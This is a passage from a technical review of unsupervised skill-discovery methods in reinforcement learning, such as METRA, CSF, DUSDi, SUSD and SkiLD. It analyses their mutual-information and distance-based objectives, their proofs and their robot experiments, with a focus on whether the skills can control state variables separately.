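| A drawer step counts as ten, similar to CSD while the drawer rarely moves | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Increasing the reward for moving the drawer encourages the agent to learn to move it, which explains CSD's success with objects. But it doesn't encourage the agent to move the drawer independently of the other variable. In all three rows, the best skill moves both variables as far as they will go.

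A distance reward can be worse than mutual information in this respect. In the corridor with four cells and two lamps, mutual information was the same for set A, which changes only the position, and set C, which also sets the lamps. If switching a lamp takes a step, set C's end states are further apart, so with long enough episodes METRA's idealised objective is higher for set C than for set A.

### More latent dimensions

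A second latent dimension makes it possible to control the robot and the drawer separately. With φ = (x, y), the skill z = (0, 1) is rewarded only for opening the drawer. Moving the robot is neither rewarded nor penalised, so the reward doesn't discourage side effects. With a slightly different direction, z = (0.1, 0.995), the best skill opens the drawer in 5 steps and then drives the robot to the far right, although a controller could stop it after the fifth step.

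But an encoder that mixes the variables can earn just as much reward. If z is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane, φ = (x, y) earns 55 × 2/π, or about 35, on average. The encoder φ = (x + y, 0), which mixes the two variables and leaves the second dimension unused, earns exactly the same average reward.

If the encoder does separate variables, it starts with those that can change the most. Park and colleagues prove that a version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, under simplifying assumptions that include the reachable states filling an ellipse. If that ellipse extended 50 units from its centre along the robot's position and 5 along the drawer's, a single latent dimension would encode only the robot's position and omit the drawer's.

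Experiments with walking robots are consistent with this account. With two latent dimensions, METRA's encoder captured the horizontal position of both the ant and the humanoid, even though the humanoid's observations were only images. LSD's encoder did the same for the ant, and its output was almost unrelated to the angles of the leg joints, which swing back and forth as the ant walks. With three, four or five latent dimensions, LSD's ant still learned mostly to travel, and some skills took it in the same direction as others.

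Discrete skills were more varied. With 16 discrete skills, an ant trained with LSD learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips. METRA's skills also became more diverse as Park and colleagues increased the number of latent dimensions or discrete skills. But a flip differs from a walk in many state variables at once, so this variety is not evidence that those variables can be controlled separately.

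### Round trips and small movements

The changes in φ add up to the difference between its values at the last state and the first, so a trajectory that ends where it started earns no total reward. A robot that opens a drawer, takes out a cup and closes the drawer gets no credit for using the drawer. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes the same problem with example motions that start and end in the same pose when the observations omit the robot's position. Adding the time or the robot's coordinates to the state doesn't solve it, because the added variable then dominates the latent space.

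*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) notes that METRA's objective also produces skills that move through the state space as fast as possible, which is not always desirable. The length of z has no effect on which behaviour is best, so a controller can shorten a movement only by stopping the skill. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) partly remedies this for repetitive movements such as walking. It adds a variable for the movement's period to METRA's direction variable, so that a controller can set period and direction independently.

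METRA gives little weight to side effects that are hard or impossible to undo. Knocking over a lamp may take one step, while standing it up again takes 30. Because distance in METRA's latent space is the same in both directions, the limit allows the two states to be at most 1 apart. This weakens control because the encoder can represent an upright lamp and a fallen one almost identically. Park and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric distance may be too restrictive in environments where many changes are hard to undo.

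### Using the symmetry of the environment

An ant on an open floor can walk north the same way it walks east, but METRA has to learn each direction separately. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Chang, Park et al., 2026) builds this symmetry into the networks. Rotating both the ant and its skill variable by 90° also rotates the policy's actions and the encoded state, so what the ant learns in one direction applies to the other three.

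Chang and colleagues tested GISD on the ant and on a four-legged robot that took images as input. For the second robot, they used left-right mirror symmetry and redesigned the floor so that its colours matched that symmetry. GISD covered more ground than METRA with the same amount of training, and controllers using its skills earned more reward. The comparison covers only these two robots, with three to five runs each.

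Restricting solutions to symmetric ones can lower the best possible score, although they argue that it does not. Their proof applies every symmetry to a best solution and averages the results, but averaging can lower the score. In the robot-and-drawer example, reversing x and z while leaving y unchanged is a symmetry of the environment. The mixed skills that score 55 break this symmetry because one opens the drawer and the other closes it. Averaging them with their mirror images makes each skill open and close the drawer equally often, and the best possible score falls to 50.

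That loss would help control, because the best symmetric encoder would then be position alone and the skills would no longer tie the drawer to the robot. But the designer has to specify the symmetry in advance, and choosing this one requires already knowing that the robot and the drawer are separate. A symmetry that reverses x, y and z together fits the mixture φ = x + y exactly, so it does not remove the mixture. Chang and colleagues have not yet tried their method on tasks with objects.

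### When a skill starts somewhere else

Control also requires a skill to have the same effect wherever the controller starts it. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effects of METRA's skills often depend on the starting point. A humanoid that always started from the same point in training walked in quite different directions when the researchers moved the starting point and kept z the same, because the policy had learned to rely on its absolute position.

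Their method, GenDa, changes what the policy can see. It trains a second encoder, whose output ℓ should contain the information about the state that φ leaves out:

maximise I(ℓ;S) − I(ℓ;φ(S)).

The policy receives ℓ instead of the state. Since φ mostly records where a walking robot is, ℓ mostly keeps its posture.

GenDa also corrects outdated labels. METRA stores each episode with the z that produced it, but the encoder φ keeps changing, so the same movement may later correspond to another direction. GenDa replaces the old label with the direction from φ(s₀) to φ(s_T) under a recent version of φ. An extra term keeps the new directions spread out, because they could otherwise all become the same.

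The table shows how often a high-level controller reached its goal with a humanoid whose state consisted of numbers, averaged over four runs.

| Task | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|
| Same start as in training, random goal | 52% | 83% |
| Random start and goal | 4% | 68% |
| Difficult maze | 0% | 41% |

From its usual start, the four-legged robot reached about as many goals with METRA (81%) as with GenDa (78%), but from random starts it reached 4% with METRA and 35% with GenDa. When Park and colleagues removed GenDa's second encoder, the robot still covered a lot of ground but did poorly from random starts. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that a controller can reuse the skills elsewhere.

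GenDa makes skills more reliable, but its objective does not separate one variable from another. It could even make handling objects harder. If φ records the position of the drawer, training encourages the second encoder to leave it out of ℓ, and the policy may then lack information about the handle it has to grasp. Park and colleagues name a different obstacle, which GenDa shares with METRA: rewarding distance encourages large movements and hinders the small, precise ones needed to handle objects.

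## How much of latent alignment is still mutual information

Park and colleagues attribute METRA's better exploration to its use of distance, which mutual information ignores. Zheng and colleagues dispute this. They analysed what METRA's algorithm computes, rather than the Wasserstein measure from which Park and colleagues derived it, and concluded that most of the algorithm still estimates mutual information. If so, the older methods explore badly mainly because of how they turn mutual information into a reward.

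### A limit on the average step

METRA's derivation requires that no step of the agent move the encoded state by more than 1. Let Δ = φ(s′) − φ(s) be this movement, the latent step. Enforcing the limit exactly would take a separate multiplier λ for every pair of neighbouring states, but METRA uses one λ for all of them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the encoder really solves a looser problem:

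maximise E[Δ·z] subject to E‖Δ‖² ≤ 1.

They prove that the average squared length is exactly 1 at the optimum. If it were lower, stretching the whole latent space would increase E[Δ·z] without breaking the limit.

Suppose half of an ant's steps reveal its skill perfectly and the other half reveal nothing. If each latent step can be at most 1 long, the best average reward is 0.5. If the limit applies only to the average squared length, the encoder can shrink the uninformative steps to 0 and stretch the others to √2, which raises the average reward to 0.71. The length of a latent step then depends on how much the step reveals about the skill, as it would with mutual information, and no longer on temporal distance.

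To test their analysis, Zheng and colleagues trained METRA on the ant for 20 million steps and measured 10,000 stored transitions. The mean of ‖Δ‖² was 0.9884. Individual values were spread around this mean, so some transitions exceeded the limit that the derivation imposes on every transition.

However, Zheng and colleagues ignore the ε in METRA's encoder loss because it is so small. The penalty is λ min(ε, 1 − ‖Δ‖²), so a short step can offset at most ε = 0.001 of another step's excess. A small ε therefore makes the limit stricter for each step, and if ε were 0, short steps could not offset long ones at all. In the example, METRA's λ would keep rising until the stretched steps shrank. The measured mean doesn't show whether METRA limits each step or only the average, since it would also be close to 1 if nearly every step were close to its own limit. The spread shows that METRA enforces the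 limit imperfectly, but not that it enforces only the average.

### The encoder's loss as a contrastive bound

The second part of the argument concerns what the encoder learns. Zheng and colleagues start from a version of the variational lower bound that uses pairs of successive states:

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[Δ·z] − E[log E exp(Δ·z′)].

Here z′ is a randomly drawn skill, and the inner average is over such skills. The first term is high when latent steps point in the direction of the skill that produced them. The second, negative term subtracts a score for how well the same steps match random skills. As in CIC, training on this bound is a form of contrastive learning.

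METRA's encoder loss has the same first term, but its second is λ(1 − E‖Δ‖²), if one ignores ε. For skills drawn evenly from all directions in d dimensions, a second-order Taylor approximation connects the two:

log E exp(Δ·z′) ≈ ‖Δ‖²/(2d).

With λ = 1/(2d), METRA's penalty therefore approximately equals the negative term, apart from a constant. In two dimensions, the predicted slope is 0.25, and Zheng and colleagues measured 0.2309 on the trained ant. The approximation is good only for short latent steps. For a step of length 1, it gives 0.25 and the exact value is 0.24, but for a step of length 3, it gives 2.25 and the exact value is 1.59. It also requires λ = 1/(2d), whereas METRA adjusts λ throughout training.

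Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing METRA's encoder loss with the contrastive bound and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. On the ant, the new version covered as much ground as the original. So the encoder doesn't need an explicit limit based on temporal distance, at least for this robot.

### What the policy reward leaves out

In DIAYN, the discriminator and the policy maximise the same bound. METRA's policy gets only the first term, Δ·z, as its reward. Zheng and colleagues call the missing negative term an "anti-exploration" term, because including it discourages the agent from exploring. The table shows its effect on the reward for a single step in a two-dimensional latent space.

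| Latent step | Reward without the negative term (METRA) | Reward with it (full bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Length 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length 1, with 0.1 of progress along z | 0.1 | −0.14 |
| Length 1, exactly along z | 1 | 0.76 |
| Length 3, exactly along z | 3 | 1.41 |
| Length 10, exactly along z | 10 | 2.06 |

Under the full bound, increasing the length from 3 to 10 adds only 0.65. Similarly, moving two skills' targets further apart adds little information once a discriminator can distinguish them. The second row may matter more early in training, when the robot can't yet move reliably in any direction. The step in that row earns less than standing still under the full bound, but more under METRA's reward.

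Zheng and colleagues interpret METRA's reward as a lower bound on an information bottleneck:

I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;φ(S′) − φ(S)).

An information bottleneck compresses data while keeping what is relevant to some question. Here the latent step should reveal the skill but otherwise carry as little information about the two states as possible. The second term estimates the entropy of the latent steps, so the reward favours less varied latent steps. Zheng and colleagues admit that this seems an odd way to encourage exploration, but explain that METRA limits the average length of latent steps and pushes each one towards its skill, while the skills point in all directions. Their proof relies on several approximations, including the Taylor approximation above, so the bottleneck is an interpretation of the reward, not an exact formula for it.

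When they put the negative term back into the policy's reward, the ant failed to discover skills. On a slide from their conference talk, they summarised the result as "Maximizing MI is not enough", where MI is mutual information. This limits their defence of mutual information, because the encoder can learn from a bound on it, but the policy needs a different reward that keeps growing after the skills have become distinguishable.

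### Contrastive Successor Features

Zheng and colleagues used these findings to build a simpler method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF). CSF trains its encoder on the contrastive bound and its policy on METRA's reward, Δ·z. It also changes how the agent estimates future rewards, using a network ψ(s,a,z) to predict the discounted sum of future latent steps as a vector, known as successor features. Because the reward is linear in the latent steps, ψ(s,a,z)·z gives the expected discounted sum of rewards.

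CSF removes λ and ε but adds a constant, ξ, which multiplies the negative term in the encoder's loss. Zheng and colleagues set it to 5. Coverage was better with ξ at 2, 5 or 10 than at 1 or below. This may be because, when latent steps point exactly along z, the contrastive bound with ξ = 1 keeps rising as they get longer, so nothing stops the encoder from stretching them. With ξ = 5 in two dimensions, the best length is about 0.41. The constant thus does much the same job as METRA's limit on distance. Because the negative term is never above zero, the objective is still a lower bound on mutual information when ξ is above 1, though a looser one.

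The form of the score was also crucial. Zheng and colleagues tried replacing Δ·z with the output of a general network that takes both states as input, and with two distance-based scores (a Gaussian and a Laplacian kernel). All three performed terribly on the ant. The general network probably fails because its outputs for successive steps don't have to cancel out when the robot returns to its starting point, whereas METRA's rewards do. An ant could then earn reward on every step by swinging a leg back and forth.

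Zheng and colleagues suggest that the score works because information about changes in state encourages coverage more than information about single states does. But the exact I(S,S′;Z), like I(S;Z), doesn't depend on distance, so the incentive to travel must come from the choices that CSF shares with METRA: the form of the score, the control of latent step length and the missing negative term.

This may be why later papers classify the methods differently. Chang and colleagues treat mutual-information methods and distance-maximising methods as separate classes. In the GenDa paper, Park and colleagues call both METRA and CSF "metric-aware", although Zheng and colleagues designed CSF as a mutual-information method.

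### Six environments and ten seeds

Zheng and colleagues compared CSF with METRA and four older methods in six environments, with ten random seeds each. The ant and the half-cheetah received numerical states, while the other robots received images. Robobin is a robot arm that can reach for and push objects. The table shows CSF's results relative to METRA's.

| Environment | Coverage | Time spent at a goal | Rewards of a high-level controller |
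|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Similar | Better | Better |
| Half-cheetah | Similar | Similar | Slightly worse at reaching goals, similar over hurdles |
| Four-legged robot | Worse | Slightly worse | Worse |
| Humanoid | Similar | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| Kitchen | Similar | Slightly worse | Not tested |
| Robobin | Much better | Similar | Not tested |

Time at a goal is a stricter measure than the usual success rate, because a robot that runs through the goal without stopping gets little credit. CSF and METRA generally beat the older methods, so the results support the claim that a method can match METRA without its explicit distance limit. They don't show that CSF is easier to use. METRA's coverage on the ant hardly depended on the settings that CSF removes, although Zheng and colleagues checked this with only two seeds. Both methods were sensitive to the number of skill dimensions,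 CSF more so, and this number had to differ between robots.

CSF did less well in the GenDa experiments. With numerical states and the usual starting point, a controller using CSF's skills reached 35% of its goals with the humanoid, 17 percentage points less than with METRA's skills, although CSF's results varied widely between runs. With the four-legged robot, it reached 50%, 31 points less than with METRA's. From random starting points, CSF's success rates fell to 8% and 1%, about as low as METRA's. Replacing the distance limit with a contrastive loss therefore doesn't make skills less dependent on where they start.

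Both methods also have trouble exploring in some environments. Neither gave stable results in a MiniHack game with five rooms connected by doors and corridors. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the discrete actions, the changing layout of the rooms and the agent's limited view are the cause. They also say it is unclear how to scale CSF to environments with more objects or randomness. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that METRA failed on a humanoid with a large state unless it received unlabelled data or a restricted set of variables to focus on.

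The experiments provide little evidence about control. Coverage counts positions in five of the six environments and completed tasks in the kitchen, and no measure in the table counts side effects. CSF's policy also has the same reward as METRA's, so it can tie the drawer to the robot's position in the same way.

### Recovering the state up to a linear map

A theoretical result from 2025 seems to promise more. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that CSF's encoder can recover the true state of the environment, even from images. More precisely,

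φ(o) = A s,

where o is the agent's observation, s is the true state as a list of d numbers, and A is a fixed d-by-d matrix. Researchers call such a result identifiability. It rules out an encoder that bends the state space or merges different states, provided that A is invertible.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- The skills are vectors of length 1 with as many components as the true state, and there are enough of them to span the whole space.
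- Every change in the true state, s′ − s, has length 1, and the changes under a skill cluster around the direction z.
- Over all skills together, changes in every direction are equally likely.
- Each change in state identifies the skill that produced it.
- The encoder uses the inner-product score and reaches the best possible value of the contrastive loss.
- The observation is a continuous function of the state, and different states never look the same.

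The second and third assumptions are strong. They require an ant's legs and body to change in every combination of directions equally often, but the body moves mostly because the legs do. Reizinger and colleagues support these assumptions with histograms from Zheng and colleagues' experiments. However, those histograms show the latent steps METRA's encoder learned on the ant, not changes in the ant's true state.

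Reizinger and colleagues tested the result on the half-cheetah, the ant and the four-legged robot. They fitted a linear map from the encoder's output to the simulator's true state and measured R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. R² was high when the agent received numerical states. With images, it was still high for the states but only moderate for the changes between them. For these results, they gave the encoder as many dimensions as the true state (29 for the ant, where Zheng and colleagues had used 2) and added skip connections, which make it easier for a network to pass its input through unchanged. With a small fixed set of skills, both coverage and R² dropped, as expected from the first assumption. With a latent space much smaller than the state, the encoder could no longer capture the state linearly, but the skills still did well on tasks.

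Even perfect recovery allows the encoder to mix variables. For a robot at position x and a drawer at y, take

φ = (x + y, x).

This encoder has an R² of 1, since x is the second number and y is the first minus the second. But the skill z = (1, 0) earns reward for driving right and opening the drawer, and z = (0, 1) earns reward only for driving right, so neither component of z corresponds to the drawer alone.

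With z = (0.71, −0.71), however, the robot's position cancels out and the reward is 0.71 times the change in y. Such a direction exists for every variable whenever A is invertible, so a continuous skill variable could in principle include a skill that is rewarded only for moving the drawer. As with φ = (x, y), though, this reward wouldn't discourage side effects.

A controller would also have to find this direction. In a latent space with 29 dimensions, a randomly drawn skill has on average only 1/29 of its squared length along any given direction, so it rarely points close to the one needed. One could calculate the direction from A, but Reizinger and colleagues could estimate A only because the simulator gave them the true state, already divided into variables.

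The theorem also doesn't show how an agent would learn to change one variable at a time. It assumes that the skills already change the state in every direction, including the one where only the drawer opens. In the corridor, set C breaks this assumption because its skills never change a lamp without also changing the robot's final position. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for entangled skills, which are the ones a controller most needs to separate.

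## Giving each state variable its own skill component

A designer who knows how the state divides into variables can use the reward to specify which variable each part of the skill should affect. Hu and colleagues do this in DUSDi (Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery). DUSDi splits the skill variable z into one component per state variable, z = (z¹, …, zᴺ), and draws each component independently from the whole numbers 1 to k. Three components with five values each give 5³ = 125 skills, and a controller can set each component separately, as a driver sets the speed, the steering and the headlights.

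The objective has two terms for each variable:

J = Σᵢ [I(Sⁱ;Zⁱ) − λ I(S¬ⁱ;Zⁱ)].

S¬ⁱ stands for all state variables except variable i. The first term is high when variable i reveals component i, and the second lowers the score when the other variables reveal it too.

In the corridor with four cells and two lamps, z would have a four-valued component for the cell and a two-valued component for each lamp. The table compares four sets of skills, with values in bits.

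| What the components do | Σ I(Sⁱ;Zⁱ) | Σ I(S¬ⁱ;Zⁱ) | J with λ = 0.1 | Plain I(S;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sets its own variable | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, except that lamp 2 is on when the two lamp components differ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| The cell component sets the cell, the others do nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The cell component sets the cell and both lamps, the others do nothing | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |

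Plain mutual information is the same in the first two rows, although in the second row a controller has to change two components to switch lamp 1 alone. It is also the same in the last two rows, which correspond to sets A and C. DUSDi's objective has different values for the two rows in each pair.

Hu and colleagues keep λ below 1 because some variables can't change unless others change too. If a robot has to press a button with a stick, the stick's position may reveal the button's component as clearly as the button does. With λ = 1, the penalty would then cancel the reward for pressing the button. With λ = 0.1, the value they used in all experiments, nine tenths of the reward remains.

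Even this small penalty matters when a variable can take more values than its skill component. A lamp with two states has no room for information about a second component, so the first term alone shows the mixture in the second row. But a lamp with four brightness levels could reveal both its own component and the other lamp's without lowering the first term. The variables in the experiments include positions, which take far more values than a component's five, so there the penalty is often all that discourages mixing.

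### Two discriminators per variable

DUSDi estimates the two terms with two discriminators for each variable. One guesses zⁱ from variable i, and the other guesses it from all the remaining variables. The reward for a step is

r = Σᵢ [log qᵢ(zⁱ|sⁱ) − λ log q¬ᵢ(zⁱ|s¬ⁱ)].

When each component has five possible values, a discriminator at chance level assigns the correct value a log-probability of log ⅕ = −1.61. Making a component perfectly predictable from its own variable therefore adds 1.61 nats to the reward, while making it completely unpredictable from the other variables adds 0.16.

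The penalty has a theoretical weakness because each discriminator provides a lower bound on mutual information, which is suitable for increasing it but not for decreasing it. Reliably decreasing it requires lowering an upper bound, since a lower bound can also fall when the discriminator gets worse. For example, if q¬ᵢ is confidently wrong and assigns the true value a probability of 1%, the penalty term adds 0.46 nats to the reward, almost three times as much as when the other variables carry no information. The policy can thus gain by changing its side effects faster than the discriminator can learn them. In DIAYN, the policy and the discriminator both raise the same bound, but here the policy lowers the bound while the discriminator raises it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an upper bound would be correct, and say they kept the lower bound because upper bounds are complicated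 to compute.

Even an exact penalty would be zero if the agent knocked over the same lamp for every value of a component, although Colaço Carr and colleagues' definition counts this as a side effect.

The reward now has 2N terms, and their sum fluctuates a lot. An ordinary value function, which predicts the discounted sum of future rewards, learns from this sum without information about which term changed. DUSDi instead trains one value function per component on that component's two terms, and adds up the N predictions to update the policy. This decomposition is exact because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Splitting the value function made little difference in the simplest environment, but the discriminators identified components much more accurately with it in the two more complex ones. Giving the other methods equally large value networks did not help them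 much.

### Measuring entanglement directly

Hu and colleagues found the near-zero disentanglement scores for plain I(S;Z) when they compared that objective with DUSDi's in three simulated environments. In 2D Gunner, a point moves around, collects ammunition and shoots at targets. In Multi-Particle, one policy steers ten agents, each of which can use only its own station. In iGibson, a robot drives around a room, looks at objects and switches appliances on and off with a remote control.

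The scores come from a metric that Eastwood and Williams developed for image encoders. One trains a model to predict each state variable from the components of z and measures how much each prediction relies on each component. Informativeness is the accuracy of these predictions. Disentanglement depends on how a component's importance is spread over the variables, and ranges from 0 if the component matters equally for all of them to 1 if it matters for only one. Even a small spread lowers the score a lot. With three variables, a component with 90% of its importance on one and 5% on each of the others scores 0.64.

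| Environment | Disentanglement, plain I(S;Z) | Disentanglement, DUSDi | Informativeness, plain I(S;Z) | Informativeness, DUSDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Gunner | 0.016 | 0.864 | 0.821 | 0.897 |
| Multi-Particle | 0.002 | 0.705 | 0.791 | 0.849 |
| iGibson | 0.017 | 0.833 | 0.752 | 0.854 |

DUSDi's score of 0.864 in 2D Gunner corresponds to components with about 97% of their importance on one variable. A third score, completeness, measures the reverse, which is how far each variable depends on only one component. The results are almost the same, with 0.75 to 0.86 for DUSDi and at most 0.024 for the plain objective.

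This is the best direct evidence that the objective causes the entanglement. Both agents had the same skill format, and the plain objective's skills were nearly as predictable as DUSDi's. Yet the plain objective's skill components affected the state variables almost indiscriminately.

The environments make separation fairly easy. In Multi-Particle, each agent has its own five of the 50 numbers in an action, and in 2D Gunner, separate numbers control moving, collecting and aiming. The policy therefore only has to connect each component to controls that are already separate. Separation is harder for a robot arm that has to move both a cup and a lid with the same gripper.

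### Thirteen tasks

Separate components should make a controller's search easier. If each component has k values and the components' effects are independent, a controller can set all components to 1, then all to 2, and so on, and learn every component's effect in k trials. If z is a single number from 1 to kᴺ, the controller may have to try all kᴺ values. In 2D Gunner this is 5 trials compared with 125, and in Multi-Particle, where DUSDi has ten components, it is 5 compared with almost 10 million. If the effect of one component depends on the value of another, as when moving a mouse depends on where the hand is, the number of trials rises to k². These counts are the best case for a controller that reasons about the structure, but the controller in the experiments learned by ordinary reinforcement learning.

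Hu and colleagues trained each method for 4 million steps without a task reward, then froze the skills and trained a controller that chose a new skill every 50 steps.

| Environment | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Walker (a two-legged robot) | Run at a set speed; reach a position |
| 2D Gunner | Shoot targets with unlimited ammunition; collect ammunition first |
| Multi-Particle | Use stations in a given order; use only the stations that offer food, not poison (three levels of difficulty each) |
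| iGibson | Look at objects in turn; check appliances; follow instructions shown on a screen |

DUSDi did better than DIAYN on all 13 tasks and better than CSD and METRA on most of them. The gap was widest on tasks with many variables, such as Multi-Particle. CIC, whose reward does not depend on which skill is running, did very badly. On Walker, DUSDi did about as well as the earlier methods. Hu and colleagues had predicted this because both Walker tasks only require moving the body from place to place, and independent components help little with that.

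The comparison with DIAYN changes both the objective and the format of the skill variable z, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from each. DIAYN's z was a single number, limited to 4,096 values in Multi-Particle. CSD and METRA had only three latent dimensions, too few to give each of ten agents its own direction. The disentanglement scores are the cleaner test of the objective.

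DUSDi also inherits DIAYN's weakness at exploration, because it rewards each component with the same kind of discriminator.

### A distance reward for each variable

Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah apply the same division to METRA's kind of reward. Their method, SUSD, gives each state variable its own encoder φᵢ and its own two-dimensional skill component. The basic reward is

r = Σᵢ (φᵢ(s′ⁱ) − φᵢ(sⁱ))·zⁱ.

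In the example with the robot at position x and the drawer at y, one encoder receives only x and the other only y, so neither can learn the mixture x + y. As before, the agent gets the most reward by moving both variables as far as possible, but it now has to learn all four combinations of moving the robot left or right and the drawer open or closed. A controller can therefore choose the drawer's direction independently of the robot's.

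It still can't guarantee that the drawer opens while the robot stays still. It can set the robot's component to 0, which removes the reward for driving but doesn't penalise it, because SUSD has no equivalent of DUSDi's second term. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah deliberately left that term out because they consider independence too restrictive an assumption.

They also suggest adding the agent's own state to each object's variable, which makes it easier to learn about contact. But the drawer's encoder then receives x as well as y and can learn x + y after all.

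The other new part is a weight for each variable. As in CSD, a model predicts the next state, here with an expected value μⁱ and a covariance Σⁱ for each variable, and the weight is

wᵢ = √[(s′ⁱ − μⁱ)ᵀ (Σⁱ)⁻¹ (s′ⁱ − μⁱ)].

Each variable's weight is roughly the number of standard deviations by which its change differs from the prediction. If the arm moves by a typical amount while the butter moves by four times its usual amount, the arm's weight is about 1 and the butter's about 4. CSD computes one such distance for the whole state, so it can't give the butter its own weight. In both methods, a movement counts for less once the agent has mastered it.

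### A rescaling that doesn't hold

To justify multiplying the reward by these weights, the SUSD paper offers a lemma. METRA-style methods maximise (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z under the limit ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ d(s,s′). According to the lemma, one can move the distance into the reward and instead maximise

d(s,s′) (φ̃(s′) − φ̃(s))·z, with ‖φ̃(s′) − φ̃(s)‖ ≤ 1.

The proof defines φ̃(s) = φ(s)/d(s,s′), which depends on the next state s′, so φ̃ isn't a function of s alone. If φ(s) is 8 and s has one neighbour at distance 1 and another at distance 4, then φ̃(s) would have to be both 8 and 2. The definition works if the distance between neighbouring states is always the same, as in METRA, but then all the weights are equal and serve no purpose.

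The two objectives can also reward different behaviour. Suppose the arm rarely opens a drawer but often bumps it shut, so opening has a weight of 4 and closing a weight of 1. For a skill meant to open the drawer, METRA's rewards for opening and closing it are 1 and −1, which cancel. With the weights, they are 4 and −1, so each round trip earns 3. The agent can collect more reward by repeatedly opening and closing the drawer than by leaving it open, at least until the model learns to predict this cycle.

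Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah adapted the proof from *Do's and Don'ts* (2024), which multiplies METRA's objective by a score, learned from instruction videos, for how desirable a behaviour is. If a designer wants such a score to change which behaviour is best, it doesn't matter that the two objectives differ. SUSD uses the weights only in the policy's reward, not in the encoders' loss, so it doesn't optimise the lemma's objective either. The evidence for the weights has to come from experiments. When Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah removed the weights, the agent did worse on tasks, and it also did worse when they removed both the weights and the separate encoders.

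### Butter in the pot

In Multi-Particle, SUSD's skills covered more positions than those of LSD, CSD, METRA, DIAYN and DUSDi, on average and for the agent that moved around least. The lead over DUSDi was particularly large, which is consistent with SUSD rewarding distance and DUSDi rewarding recognisable skills. Controllers using SUSD's skills generally did best on the Multi-Particle and kitchen tasks. On the ant and the half-cheetah, whose states SUSD treated as a single variable, it did about as well as the earlier distance-based methods.

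Another test measured what the encoders retain by having a small network reconstruct the state from their output. The table gives the network's mean squared error.

| Method | 2D Gunner | Kitchen | Multi-Particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSD | 0.080 | 0.014 | 0.060 |
| METRA | 0.186 | 0.028 | 0.147 |
| LSD | 0.224 | 0.038 | 0.308 |
| CSD | 0.404 | 0.049 | 0.313 |

SUSD's encoders output two dimensions per state variable, or 20 in Multi-Particle, whereas METRA and CSD normally used two in total. More dimensions make reconstruction easier, so SUSD's lower reconstruction errors are only weak evidence for its objective. In a fairer comparison on the Multi-Particle tasks, METRA and CSD also had 20 dimensions and still did worse than SUSD.

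In the kitchen test with random skills, SUSD completed each of the four tasks at least occasionally, while METRA, CSD and LSD never completed any. Each score is the number of steps, out of 10,000, during which the task's condition held.

| Task | SUSD | DUSDi | METRA, CSD and LSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butter in the pot | 39.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Meatball in the pot | 58.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pot on the stove | 20.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
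| Pot on the target | 13.8 | 0 | 0 |

The improvement over zero is progress, since a controller can't learn to use a result that its skills never produce, but it is small. The butter was in the pot for 0.4% of the time, which is less than the 50 steps that a single skill ran. None of these tests measures whether a component leaves the other variables unchanged.

### Skills defined by what touches what

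Rewarding an agent for moving butter and a pot separately doesn't specifically encourage it to put the butter in the pot. *SkiLD* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024) therefore rewards the agent for making variables influence one another. Each skill has two parts: a graph g that specifies which variables should affect which, and a number b that works like DIAYN's skill variable. For example, g may require the rag to affect the car, which happens when the robot wipes the car with a wet rag, and different values of b should lead to distinguishable ways of wiping.

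To detect an influence, the method compares two predictions of a variable's next value, one that uses variable j and one that doesn't. If a model gives the opening of a refrigerator door a probability of 90% when it knows where the robot is and 10% when it doesn't, the logarithm of the ratio is log 9, or 2.2 nats. Above a threshold, SkiLD counts this as an influence of the robot on the door. The skill's reward is

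r = 1[graph produced = graph requested] × (1 + λ log q(b|s,g)),

where the bracket is 1 if the graphs match and 0 otherwise. A separate policy chooses which graph to practise next, from those the agent has already produced, and gets a reward of 1/√C for a graph seen C times. A graph seen four times earns 0.5 and one seen 100 times earns 0.1.

In a grid world with a dirty car, a rag, a sink, soap and a bucket, random skills from DIAYN and CSD handled only one object at a time, such as picking up the rag. SkiLD's skills also soaked the rag in the sink and cleaned the car with it. Across four environments, controllers using SkiLD's skills did best on nine of ten tasks. On the two hardest, washing the rag with soap and cutting a peach with a knife, only SkiLD ever succeeded, and it was far from reliable. Without the graphs, performance dropped to zero.

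Wang and colleagues tested SkiLD on ten tasks. For six of them, spread across two environments, they found it hard to detect influences with a learned model and took the true ones from the simulator instead.

Wang and colleagues also had to simplify the method in a way that weakens control. They trained one policy per variable and compared only that variable's row of the graph, because a single policy for all graphs rarely learned anything, not even to move the robot. As a result, a robot cleaning the car gets the same reward whether or not it knocks over a lamp. Requiring the whole graph to match would discourage many such side effects, because knocking over the lamp would produce an extra influence and the robot would get no reward for that step.

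### Why contact is hard to learn

*Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (Shen, Chuck et al., 2026) suggests a reason why objects remain difficult even when the algorithm knows which variables belong to them. Its agents receive a goal rather than a skill, but they learn an inner product of two encoders with a contrastive loss, much as CSF does. The inner product estimates how likely the agent is to reach a goal after taking an action in a given state.

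While a robot walks, its actions affect its position all the time, and a smooth representation can predict where it will be in one step or in fifty. An object follows two different rules:

y′ = f₀(y) without contact, and y′ = f₁(u, y, a) with contact,

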